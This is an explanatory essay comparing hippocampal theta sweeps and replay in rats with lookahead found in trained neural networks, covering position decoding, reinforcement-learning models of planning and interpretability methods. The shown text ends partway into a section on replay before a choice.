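# Representations of the future in planning: hippocampal replay and the lookahead found in trained networks

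## Planning, cached answers and the tools for reading neural activity

A prospective representation is activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for a future state, action or word. Neuroscientists have found such activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory and navigation depend on. While a rat pauses in a maze, cells there can fire in an order that traces a path the rat has yet to run. Computer scientists have found comparable activity in trained networks that play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles or write rhyming verse. Partway through the computation, this activity carries information about moves or words several steps ahead.

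Planning means choosing by representing possible future states or actions and letting them change the choice. A cached answer is a choice based on values, habits or patterns stored by earlier learning, without computing possible futures at the time. Both can produce the same good choice, and activity that represents the future can accompany either. When a rat turns left in a maze out of habit, cells that represent the left arm may well fire before it gets there. So for rats and networks alike, the question is whether the activity helps to make the choice or only accompanies a choice made another way.

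### Place cells, theta and ripples

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of an environment, called the cell's place field. Different cells have fields in different places, so researchers can work out roughly where a rat is from the combined firing of a few dozen cells. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, describe how place cells "remap" when a rat enters an unfamiliar enclosure, meaning that their fields move relative to one another and their firing rates change. Researchers who want to read positions from place cells therefore have to measure the fields again in each environment.

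While a rat runs or explores, the electrical signal from its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second. This theta rhythm orders the firing of place cells, as Drieu and Zugaro (2019) explain in *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the cell's place field, then earlier in each successive cycle as the rat crosses the field. At any moment the rat is inside several overlapping fields, and the cells whose fields it has nearly left fire earlier in the cycle than the cells whose fields it has just entered. Each cycle, about an eighth of a second long, therefore contains a compressed sequence of firing that runs from places just behind the rat to places just ahead. The part of the sequence that moves outward from the rat's position is called a theta sweep.

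When the rat stops to eat or falls asleep, theta fades and sharp-wave ripples appear. These are bursts of 40 to 120 milliseconds during which the signal oscillates at 140 to 250 cycles per second and many place cells fire close together. Replay, which occurs mostly in these bursts, is the fast reactivation of place cells in an order that traces a path, forward or in reverse. A typical replay event lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and traces the path about 20 times faster than the rat ran it.

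Researchers have often looked for replay during ripples or bursts of firing across the whole population. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, instead searched for smooth runs of decoded positions, whether or not a ripple occurred. In recordings from three rats over 37 sessions, about 20% of the replays occurred with neither a ripple nor a burst. Ripples and replay are thus distinct, though they usually coincide, and a search limited to ripples will miss some replays.

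### Layers, activations and the forward pass

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, the closest thing a network has to firing rates. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. The number of layers limits how many steps of computation a forward pass can perform in sequence, which matters when assessing claims that a network looks many moves ahead.

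A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Activations from earlier tokens remain available to later passes, so something computed at the start of a line of verse can affect the word at its end. Recurrent networks, which are used in game-playing agents, carry activations from one time step to the next, so they can spread a computation over several steps.

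Most experiments on planning in networks use trained networks whose weights no longer change. The weights hold general lessons from training, while anything specific to the current board or poem has to appear in the activations. A cached answer in a network is a learned mapping from familiar input patterns directly to an output. Planning would require activations that represent what could happen next from the current input, and an output that depends on those activations.

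### Decoding a position from spikes

A decoder is a statistical model that reads a variable, such as position, from neural activity. The standard decoder for place cells is Bayesian and needs two sets of data. The first comes from a stretch of running, during which the researchers measure each cell's average firing rate at each position: the number of spikes fired there, divided by the time the rat spent there. The second is the short window of activity that they want to interpret. The decoder then gives every position x a probability:

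P(x | n) ∝ P(x) · ∏ᵢ [ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ · exp(−τ fᵢ(x)) ]

P(x | n) is the probability that the activity stands for position x, given the spike counts n. P(x) is the prior, the probability of x before looking at the spikes. The symbol ∏ multiplies the contributions of all the cells, indexed by i. fᵢ(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at position x, nᵢ is the number of spikes cell i fired in the window, and τ is the length of the window. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each score by the total of all the scores makes the probabilities add up to 1.

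The formula follows from Bayes' rule and two assumptions. The first is that each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a given average rate. A cell with rate f then fires n spikes in a window of length τ with probability (τf)ⁿ exp(−τf) / n!. The second is that the cells fire independently of one another at a given position, so their probabilities multiply. The factors τⁿ and n! drop out because they are the same for every position.

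Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and once a second in the right arm, and the two arms are equally likely beforehand. If the cell fires once in a 50-millisecond window, the left arm scores 20 × exp(−1), about 7.4, and the right arm scores 1 × exp(−0.05), about 0.95. That makes the left arm 89% likely. A second spike raises it to 99%. Silence is also evidence, because of the exponential term. If the cell doesn't fire, the scores are 0.37 and 0.95, and the probability of the left arm falls from 50% to 28%.

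Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998) reported an early test of the method in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*. They measured the fields of 25 place cells over seven minutes in one rat on a figure-of-eight track, then decoded the rat's position over the next seven minutes and compared it with the tracked position. Bayesian methods did especially well with a continuity constraint, which penalises sudden jumps in decoded position. The smallest errors were within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum.

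Decoder settings that work well for tracking a running rat can be unsuitable for detecting replay. With 20 to 30 cells, Zhang and colleagues found that the best window was about one second, which combines eight theta cycles into a single estimate. Replay studies commonly use windows of around 10 milliseconds, so each estimate is based on fewer spikes. A prior based on where the rat spent its time would bias estimates towards the places it visited most when the evidence is weak, so replay studies generally make all positions equally likely. A continuity constraint would make the decoded positions smoother, but that smoothness is supposed to be evidence that the cells traced a path. Widloski and Foster therefore used a decoder that treated each window independently.

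While a rat is running, its true position can be used to check the decoder. That check isn't available when the rat sits at one end of a track and the decoder returns the other end. In the 1998 study, the decoded path tended to jump about erratically when the animals stopped running. Some of these jumps may be noise and others meaningful, but the formula returns a distribution over places either way, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Researchers therefore compare the decoded path with paths decoded from scrambled data, which is called a shuffle test.

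### Reading a network, and interfering with it

The probe is the counterpart of the decoder in work on artificial networks. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which is written w·h + b, where h is the list of activations. Researchers fit w and b on many inputs with known answers, such as chess positions labelled with the move the network goes on to play two turns later, and then test the probe on inputs it has not seen. They keep the probe linear because a more powerful one could work out the answer itself from raw information about the board. Even a linear probe needs a comparison, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

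A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable in a form that is easy to extract, but not that any later part of the network extracts it. Suppose a network picks its moves in a maze by the rule "turn towards the brighter wall", and in the training mazes the brighter wall is always on the side with the food. A probe for the food's location would succeed even though the network never represents food. Probes for information about the future are especially prone to this problem because the future is usually predictable from the present. If a rat always goes left after a certain tone, the activity of any cell that responds to the tone can be used to predict the left turn, even if the cell responds only to the tone. The same caution applies to the position decoder. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between the technical aim of extracting information from a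 neural population and the biological aim of asking which extraction methods a brain could feasibly use.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of activity, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Activation patching does this with two inputs. The researcher runs the network on the first input and saves its activations. She then runs it on the second, replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the patched activity carried information that later layers used. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the relevant information is.

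Ablation removes a piece of activity by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. The researcher then checks what gets worse. Steering adds or suppresses a chosen pattern of activity to change what the network's activity represents. It is useful for testing claims about planning because they lead to a specific prediction about its effect. If activity representing a future word guides the words before it, then replacing that activity with activity for a different word should produce a different but sensible lead-up to the new word.

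All of these methods can mislead. An ablation can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and the output may then fail for reasons unrelated to the variable being tested. It can also miss a real contribution if another part of the network supplies the same information. A large enough push can disturb almost anything. Patching has the advantage that each saved activation came from a real input, but combining it with new activations may still produce an unnatural state. An intervention is convincing when it causes a specific change in the output and a control intervention of similar size does not.

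Neuroscientists apply the same logic with less precise tools. They can silence cells or interrupt ripples, but they cannot yet copy the activity of one theta cycle into another. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues say that more precise techniques for identifying and perturbing particular activity patterns are needed for firm evidence that replay has a function in memory or goal-directed behaviour.

Even a perfect intervention would show only that the activity affects the choice. The activity could still be a forecast stored long ago. Distinguishing a stored forecast from planning requires a different kind of test, and the clearest account of that test comes from reinforcement learning.

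### Three ways to choose

Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent learns from reward. It describes the world as a set of states (such as places in a maze), the actions available in each, the rewards R, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, use this framework to compare ways of choosing that differ in what the agent stores and what it computes when it makes a decision.

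The cheapest is to store a value for each action. Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. In the version that Wittkuhn, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in minds and machines*, give, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the stored value implied. To choose an action, the agent only compares stored values, which is quick, but each Q value is a single total with no record of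 where the reward came from. This kind of learning is called "model-free".

The second method stores a forecast of places and keeps it separate from the rewards. The successor representation M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows its usual policy, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

with the sum running over all states s′. In words: for each place, multiply how much the agent expects to be there by what it is worth, and add up. This takes one round of multiplication and addition at the moment of choice. The price is memory, since a world with 100 states needs a table of 10,000 entries.

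Planning with a model stores only single steps, which action leads where and what reward each step brings. At the moment of choice the agent chains these together:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Calculating V(s) requires V(s′) for the next states, which requires the values of the states after those, and so on through the possible futures. The calculation is slow, and impossible to complete in a large world, but it uses the agent's current knowledge.

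The successor representation makes prospective activity hard to interpret. Suppose a rat is at the start of a maze and its cells carry one row of the successor matrix M. Their activity would represent places ahead and help determine the rat's choice, so silencing it would impair that choice. But the rat would be using a forecast it had learned earlier rather than computing the future at the time, which makes this a cached answer, though an unusually flexible one.

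A sweep of activity doesn't by itself show that an animal is planning, either. A finished row of M contains only totals, not individual steps, but Russek and colleagues point out that a simple network could compute such a row when needed. The network has one node per place, and the strength of the connection from one node to another equals the discounted probability of going from the first place to the second. When the node for the current place is activated, activity spreads to the places one step away, then two steps, then three. Adding up these waves gives the row of M. An observer with a decoder would see firing move outward from the animal's position, even though the computation had not used rewards or compared options.

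### Two changes to a small maze

The three methods lead to the same choices as long as the world stays as it was during learning. To distinguish them, an experimenter changes something and tests the animal before it can relearn by trial and error. A small maze is enough for this test. Going left from the start leads through room L to box A, which holds 4 pellets, and going right leads through room R to box B, which holds 2. After plenty of practice, and ignoring discounting, all three methods give left a value of 4 and right a value of 2, so an animal using any of them goes left.

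The experimenter then cuts the food in A to 1 pellet and places the animal directly in A, so it learns of the change without making the journey from the start. The cached chooser goes left because its stored value for "left from the start" is still 4, and only a trip that begins with that action could revise it. The chooser with a successor representation still predicts that left ends in A, but it looks up A's new reward, compares that 1 pellet with the 2 on the right, and goes right, as does the planner.

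The second test restores the rewards to 4 and 2 and swaps the exits, so that L now leads to B and R leads to A. The animal starts from L and from R a few times and learns where each now leads, but it never makes the trip from the start. The planner chains left to L to B for 2 pellets and right to R to A for 4, so it goes right. The animal's experience updates the successor representation's forecasts for L and R, but the stored forecast for "left from the start" still contains A, so the successor representation chooses left, as does the cached chooser.

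| Chooser | After training | A cut to 1 pellet | Exits swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | left 4, right 2: goes left | left 4, right 2: goes left | left 4, right 2: goes left |
| Successor representation | left 4, right 2: goes left | left 1, right 2: goes right | left 4, right 2: goes left |
| Planning with a model | left 4, right 2: goes left | left 1, right 2: goes right | left 2, right 4: goes right |

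Both tests derive from the psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In latent learning, a rat explores a maze, discovers food in one spot, and then has to get there from the maze's starting point. In the detour task, a barrier blocks the familiar path. Russek and colleagues simulated both tasks and stress that the failures are categorical, in that they found no parameter settings that would let a failing method pass.

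To distinguish planning from the use of cached values, a test must place the change further from the choice than any short look-ahead could reach. In the example, the cached chooser and the successor representation attach their stored predictions to the actions "left" and "right" at the start. Suppose instead that the agent stored one value for each room and looked one step ahead to compare them. After the exit swap, it would have learned from direct experience that L is worth 2 and R is worth 4, so it would go right and look like a planner. The model-free algorithm in the simulations by Russek and colleagues also looked one step ahead, but it failed because the changes in their mazes lay further away.

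They also describe a third test, which identifies an agent that recomputes its forecast every time but bases it on its old habits. In this test, room R has a second exit to a box C that was always empty, so the animal has learned never to go there. The experimenter then puts 10 pellets in C and sets the animal down in the box to find them. A full planner considers every exit from R and heads right. The agent with old habits assumes it would go from R to B as usual, so it still values going right at 2 and goes left, even though it knows the map and knows about the food.

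People use a mixture of strategies. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers sequences of pictures that ended in rewards, then changed either the rewards or the links between pictures. The volunteers adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed links, which neither pure caching of values nor pure planning predicts. They still adjusted somewhat to changed links, which they could not have done using the successor representation alone. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write that there is substantial evidence that people and animals use successor representations, but that how they learn them is still an open question.

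A cached system can pass both tests if it has time to refresh its values offline, between the change and the choice. After the exit swap, the animal has learned that L is worth 2 and R is worth 4. Suppose that, while it rests, its brain reactivates two old experiences, "left from the start leads to L" and "right from the start leads to R", and applies the ordinary learning rule to each. With enough repetitions, the stored value of left falls to 2 and that of right rises to 4. Back at the start, the animal chooses the action with the higher stored value and goes right at once, as a planner would. The same process can let a cached system pass the reward-change test, provided the reactivated experiences include the step from L to A.

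Computer scientists call this arrangement Dyna, after an architecture by Richard Sutton. Replay during rest is an obvious candidate for its biological version. When Russek and colleagues allowed too few of these offline updates, the system with cached action values failed every test again. An experimenter can use this by shortening the rest period or filling it with a distracting task. An animal that plans would still have to plan at the choice point, while one that relies on refreshed values would go back to turning left.

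## Rats pausing at a choice point and the theta sweeps that run ahead of them

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head towards one path and then the other, perhaps several times, before it runs. The psychologist Karl Muenzinger described this behaviour in the 1930s and called it vicarious trial and error (VTE), because the rat seemed to be trying out its options without taking them. Tolman took up the term and counted the head movements while rats learned to tell a rewarded door from an unrewarded one.

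VTE was infrequent at first, rose around the time the rats began to choose correctly, and declined with further practice once they had mastered the problem. It rose again when trained rats faced a harder pair of doors, closer in brightness. The pauses peaked when the rats knew enough to have something to compare but had not yet formed a habit. This is evidence against confusion as the cause, since confused rats should have paused most at the start, when they knew least. Tolman took the pattern as evidence that rats actively select and compare what they perceive instead of responding passively to it.

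Cached values could also produce this rise and fall. Early in training, neither door has much stored value, so neither attracts the rat. Midway through, the values have grown but are still close, and small fluctuations could turn the rat's head one way and then the other. After long practice, one value is much higher and the rat goes straight to that door. Alternatively, the rat may have turned its head simply to look at the doors, which were in plain view.

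*The hippocampus and exploration* (Johnson, Varberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a task in which rats choose between two objects they can't see from the choice point. The rats first learn where the objects are in an E-shaped maze, then spend time with one of them until they lose interest in it. Back in the maze, they tend to take the arm that leads to the object they have encountered less recently. Damage to the fornix, a fibre bundle that connects the hippocampus to other regions, impairs this preference when the objects are out of sight but not when they are visible. So a rat at a junction can use its memory of what lies further on. But the experiment measured where the rats went, not how they paused, so it can't show that the remembering happens during VTE. Testing that requires recording from the hippocampus during the pause.

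### Sweeps down each arm

In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded groups of cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, as rats ran mazes built from T-junctions. They decoded position from this activity over windows short enough to catch changes within a single pause. As a rat made its decision, the decoded position swept ahead of the animal's real location, first down one path and then down the other. This also happened at other important moments, such as when a rat was recovering from an error.

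The sweeps ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, so they were unlikely to be a memory of the path it had just taken. The electrical signal showed strong theta and no sharp-wave activity during the sweeps, which distinguishes them from the replay that occurs in ripples. The sweeps covered both arms before a single choice, so a sweep down one arm did not mean the rat would take it.

An animal comparing its options might well produce activity like this, but the simple network from the previous section might too, and its activity spreads outward along learned connections without comparing anything. Johnson and Redish had established that the hippocampus represents the paths ahead at about the time a rat appears to deliberate. As Quanta Magazine's *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* points out, they had not investigated whether left and right came up at random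 or in some order, and the order turned out to be the most surprising part.

### Left and right on alternate cycles

Animals sometimes have to choose a path without stopping, as when fleeing a predator, so Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, looked for representations of the future in rats moving at around 50 centimetres a second. The maze was W-shaped. On each trip out of the centre arm, the rat had to turn into the outer arm it had not visited last, with no external signal to guide it. If a cell with its place field in the right arm fires while the rat is still in the centre arm, and the rat then turns left, the cell is representing neither where the rat is nor where it is about to go.

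In recordings of 1,756 cells from 12 rats, some pairs of cells alternated very regularly. A left-arm cell fired on one theta cycle, a right-arm cell fired on the next, and then the left-arm cell fired again. This was unexpected because place cells normally fire on successive cycles. About 8 to 9% of the cell-pair samples showed this pattern.

To test whether whole populations alternated, Kay and colleagues decoded position as the rats approached the junction and counted every stretch in which the decoded arm switched on four or more successive cycles. Some stretches this long will occur by chance, since a fair coin alternates over four tosses one time in eight. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, and the real data contained more alternation than almost all of the shuffled versions (P = 0.0034). Of the 141 individual stretches, 93 also passed their own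 shuffle test. Within a cycle, activity for the arm not chosen fell mainly in the second half, after activity for the rat's current position. The full sequence was roughly current position, left arm, current position, right arm.

Two further results complicate the link with deliberation. The alternation was common when the rats ran fast without any head scanning, so it doesn't depend on VTE. And the decoded activity did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn, at least in rats that were still improving at the task. A comparison of two options has to end with one being chosen, and the alternation showed no sign of that. Other brain areas might make the decision using what the hippocampus supplies, but we can't tell from these recordings whether they do.

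Like the cells for the two arms, cells that represent opposite heading directions fired on alternate cycles. Loren Frank, who led the group, suggested to Quanta Magazine that the rat might be considering whether to turn around. Kenneth Kay took the finding as a sign that the hippocampus does more than predict what comes next. The group developed this view in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, arguing that such firing fits a general process of generating alternatives better than one that projects experience forward in time.

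### Sweeps where there is nothing to choose

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal-hippocampal maps of space*, found that alternation occurs even in an open arena with no arms, so it doesn't depend on a choice between two arms. They recorded place cells together with grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In freely moving rats, both kinds of cell represented a position that swept straight outward from the animal in each theta cycle, to the left on one cycle and to the right on the next.

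A group of direction-selective cells in the neighbouring parasubiculum alternated in step with the sweeps. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the direction these cells represent swings about 30 degrees to either side of the rat's heading. Some sweeps reached places the rat had never visited and could not get to. The alternation continued during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep.

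Vollan and colleagues describe the sweeps as a way of looking around. It's hard to see a sweep through a wall as a plan for where to run, and it can't be the memory of an earlier run, since the rat never made one. They found that an algorithm designed to cover as much of the surrounding space as possible over successive sweeps would produce the observed directions. In an interview with Norwegian SciTech News (2025), Edvard Moser, one of the senior researchers, compared the pattern to the echolocation of bats that send out sound in alternating directions. The grid may also explain how far the sweeps go. A grid cell's pattern repeats after a fixed distance, and the sweeps extend up to half that distance, which avoids confusing one part of the map with another.

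In a maze, straight sweeps at an angle to the rat's heading should go off into empty space, yet Kay and colleagues had decoded runs of activity along the arms. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, found that the decoder may explain this. A decoder can return only positions where researchers have measured the cells' firing, which in a maze are positions on the track. Nakano and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-maze with sweeps that ignored the walls and pointed 20 degrees left or right of its heading. Each simulated place cell fired according to its straight-line distance from the moving tip of the sweep. When the tip was in the empty space to the left of the stem, the decoder chose the best match on the track. Over a whole cycle, the result looked like a sweep up the stem and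 into the left arm.

They then examined recordings that Vollan and colleagues had made of 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells in the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum of one rat on an M-shaped maze. Hippocampal activity alternated between left and right at the junction, as expected. It also alternated when the rat returned from an outer arm, where the rule always requires the same turn, and at the maze's outer corners, where there is only one way to go. At the junction, the entorhinal and parasubicular cells fired about 35 milliseconds before hippocampal cells representing the same direction.

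In the simulation, straight sweeps overshoot the arms as the rat nears the junction, so cells with fields in the arms should fire most a little before it. If sweeps followed the track, firing should keep rising until the rat reached the junction. In the recordings, firing peaked early, although with 21 cells the result only just reached significance. The shape of the track may also explain another result from Kay and colleagues, that cells skipped cycles more when the rat was approaching the junction than when it was running back down the centre arm. On the way back there is only one arm ahead, so left and right sweeps would both decode to the same stretch of track.

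All of this comes from one rat, and the 35-millisecond lead shows which activity came first, not that it caused the other. Alternation at a forced turn also doesn't prove that alternation is useless at a real junction, because the brain could use the same routine scan to make a decision there. Nakano and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that their account does not easily explain. A group that included Frank had recorded theta activity representing physically remote places, and this activity changed within a session as the rules and rewards changed.

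One proposed test uses an F-shaped maze, in which both choice arms lie to the right of the stem. If sweeps alternate between the two arms, the task must be shaping them. If they still swing left into empty space and right towards the arms, then rats that do worse on the F than on the T were probably using the sweeps, while rats that do just as well are likely choosing some other way.

### Sweeps towards a goal

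In most mazes a rat faces and runs towards the food, so a forward sweep could represent the direction of its head, its movement or its goal. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, separated these directions with recordings from the honeycomb maze, which has 61 hexagonal platforms that rise and sink independently. The rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, it steps onto one, and the process repeats until it reaches an unmarked goal platform. It can seldom head straight for the goal, and it often turns around while it waits.

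The researchers decoded about 138,000 sweeps from roughly a hundred place cells in each of five rats. Sweep directions clustered most strongly around the goal direction, moderately around the direction of movement and only weakly around head direction. When a rat was moving away from the goal, its sweeps ran backwards, from places in front of it to places behind it. On these journeys, individual cells therefore tended to fire later in each successive theta cycle, instead of earlier as they usually do.

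Yu and colleagues also compared the last five seconds of waiting before correct choices, in which the rat took the platform nearer the goal, with the same period before errors. They corrected for distance from the goal, because rats made more errors when they were far away and sweeps clustered differently at different distances. Sweeps pointed more consistently at the goal before correct choices (P = 0.03, in a one-sided test on five rats). This is the most direct link between sweeps and good choices in any of these studies, but it's a correlation. A rat that remembers the goal well at that moment should have sharper sweeps and also choose better, whether or not the sweeps contribute to the choice.

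During the wait the rat doesn't yet know which two platforms will rise, so the sweeps can't be comparing them. Sweep direction was also unrelated to the way the rat moved next. The sweeps could instead give the rat a bearing on the goal, which it can use to judge the platforms once they appear. Yu and colleagues regard this bearing as a key element of planning. A planner could use it, but an agent could also store a bearing and follow it without representing what any particular step would lead to.

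In another part of the experiment, the researchers moved the goal. In the four rats that learned the change, sweeps then pointed more towards the new goal than the old one. (The fifth kept going to the original platform and was left out of the analysis.) This shows that the sweeps follow the current goal, but it doesn't separate planning from cached answers. The researchers trained the rats to reach the new platform before recording, over six days in one case, so ordinary relearning could have updated any stored bearing.

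Yu and colleagues found the same goal bias in older recordings from four rats in an open arena with 36 wells. The rats alternated between searching for a randomly placed reward and returning to a fixed home well, and the bias roughly doubled on the trips home. The researchers also added a goal-direction signal to a computer model of the circuit that produces alternating sweeps. The model's sweeps turned towards the goal with this signal and went back to alternating without it, which suggests how one circuit could produce both patterns. The source of such a signal in a real brain is unknown, but they suggest the retrosplenial cortex or the medial prefrontal cortex.

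When rats can run directly to a goal in an open arena, their theta sweeps include both left-right alternating sweeps and sweeps towards the goal. In *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, a team including Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz of Cornell University recorded large numbers of hippocampal cells while rats either foraged at random for water or learned the locations of three water sources, which moved from session to session. During random foraging, the sweeps alternated between left and right. When the rats navigated from memory, sweeps towards the learned goals appeared among the alternating ones. The goal-directed sweeps predicted the rat's path to the goal and were coordinated with prefrontal cortex activity, and later ripples preferentially replayed them.

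Differences between the arenas probably explain why the prediction of the coming path seems to conflict with the honeycomb result. A rat with a clear run to the water usually goes to it, so activity that represents the goal will also predict the path. The disagreement about mechanism is harder to reconcile. Fernandez-Ruiz's team attribute the goal-directed sweeps partly to hippocampal cells tuned to the direction of the goal relative to the animal. Yu and colleagues also found such cells, but the cells fired no more during goal-directed sweeps than during others.

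Both experiments relied on places that the rats had learned. In August 2026, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues reported in *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* that sweeps can follow a target without such learning. They recorded hundreds of cells in the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum while rats searched for crumbs or chased food dangling from a string. During the chase, the left-right sweeps narrowed and pointed towards the food, even when the rat couldn't reach it. When a rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned towards it before the animal did. The sweeps also preceded head turns in rats standing still, and they reversed when a rat walked backwards. The preprint, *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain's spatial navigation circuit*, adds that ordinary head-direction signals stayed aligned with the head throughout, so the sweeps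 were not just following those signals.

### Planning or attention

Mesa describes an emerging consensus that the brain scans left and right by default and directs its sweeps when the animal has a goal or something interests it. Researchers still disagree about what directed sweeps are for.

Redish regards goal-oriented sweeps in the hippocampus as some kind of planning signal, which may explore or evaluate possible routes. Fernandez-Ruiz similarly describes a sweep as simulating a possible journey, much as a person might imagine going to the shop and then to a bar. He thinks hippocampal sweeps can explore internal representations unrelated to what the animal currently senses, but he told Mesa that their exact purpose is still debated.

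Moser leans towards interpreting the sweeps as attention, because they track the target even when a rat is chasing food on a string and doesn't need to remember a location or work out a route. He concedes that showing attention in the strict sense requires more, mainly evidence that the animal is ignoring something else. He would also call the sweeps a short-distance planning mechanism, but stresses that planning in general requires more than sweeps.

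Neil Burgess, a senior member of the honeycomb team, combines the two readings. In *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he suggests that sweeps may solve the old puzzle of how the hippocampus represents where an animal wants to go as well as where it is. Commenting on Moser's results, he told Mesa that sweeps go wherever the rat is thinking about going.

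On the present evidence, it is safer to describe the sweeps as attention than as planning, because attention covers sweeps toward both a remembered platform and a dangling piece of food. To count as planning, the sweeps would have to represent possible futures in a way that changes the choice, and each experiment shows only part of that. Kay and colleagues found sweeps that represented two alternative futures, but no reliable relation to the choice. Yu and colleagues found a relation to the quality of the choice, but the sweeps represented a single goal and not the available options. Attention and planning are compatible, because an animal that plans has to direct its attention to one possibility or another, and a sweep might be how it does so.

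Theta usually fades when a rat stops, but Wang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations*, found bouts of it in rats standing still during a working-memory task. Compared with theta sequences during running, the sequences in these bouts occurred at a shifted phase of the cycle and more often represented distant places, especially the rat's next choice. They matched the coming decision more closely than the even alternation on the W-maze did. They could still reflect an intention held in memory, since a rat in such a task may choose its next turn before it stops. Ripples during the same pauses also represented future locations, but they were rare and favoured the places the rats visited most.

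## Replay before a choice: a plan or a record of the past

A rat that stops to drink between runs often stays put for several seconds, during which its place cells may replay a path through the maze. If the rat is about to choose where to go, the replay could be a preview of one of its options. It could also be a memory of the run it just finished, or a way of maintaining older memories. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the replayed paths with those the rat took before and afterwards.

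### Forward and reverse replay

On a straight track, many place cells fire only when the rat runs in one direction. Suppose that five of these cells, A to E, fire in alphabetical order as a rat runs from the top of the track to the bottom. A replay is forward if they fire in the same order during a ripple, and reverse if they fire in the opposite order. Without one-way cells, a reverse replay of a run down the track would look just like a forward replay of a run up it.

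Researchers first found replay in sleeping rats, whose cells fired in the same order as during earlier runs. Foster and Wilson then recorded from awake rats pausing between runs and found that the cells tended to fire in reverse order. Drieu and Zugaro note that this happened even after a rat's first lap of a new track.

A rat that has only run from A to E has never experienced the order E to A, so its brain must produce the reversed sequence some other way. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, gives a simple explanation. When two connected cells in CA3 fire close together, their connections strengthen in both directions, whichever fires first. After one run down the track, activity can therefore pass from the cells for E to those for D, as well as from D to E. When the rat stands at E, its surroundings excite the cells for E first, and the activity runs back to those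 for A.

Reverse order also helps with learning from rewards. Under the learning rule for cached action values, each step takes its value from the reward it brings and the stored value of the next step. Suppose the rat finds food at E for the first time. In a reverse replay, the step from D to E gains value first, then the step from C to D gains some of that value, and so on back to A in a single pass. A single forward pass would change only the last step's value, because the later steps would still have no value when the earlier ones were updated.

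Both kinds of replay are fast. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded replays that lasted 104 milliseconds on average and traced paths 40 centimetres to 2 metres long. A replay that traced a one-metre path in that time would move at about ten metres a second.

Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019), in *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*, found that forward and reverse replays came in mixed order throughout each pause a rat made on a track more complicated than a straight line. Replay was most frequent in the middle of the pause. Earlier recordings on straight tracks had suggested that reverse replay occurred as the rat arrived at the end and forward replay just before it set off again. That division would have made it easy to assign reverse replay to learning and forward replay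 to planning.

### Paths to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster looked for planning in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. A rat first had to find liquid chocolate in a well that the experimenters had picked at random. The next reward was always in the "home" well, and then the search began again. The home well stayed in one place all day and moved the next day. The rats took much shorter routes to the home well than to the random ones, so they clearly remembered where it was. The random wells didn't repeat during the first 19 rounds of each day, so every trip home in those rounds started from a new place.

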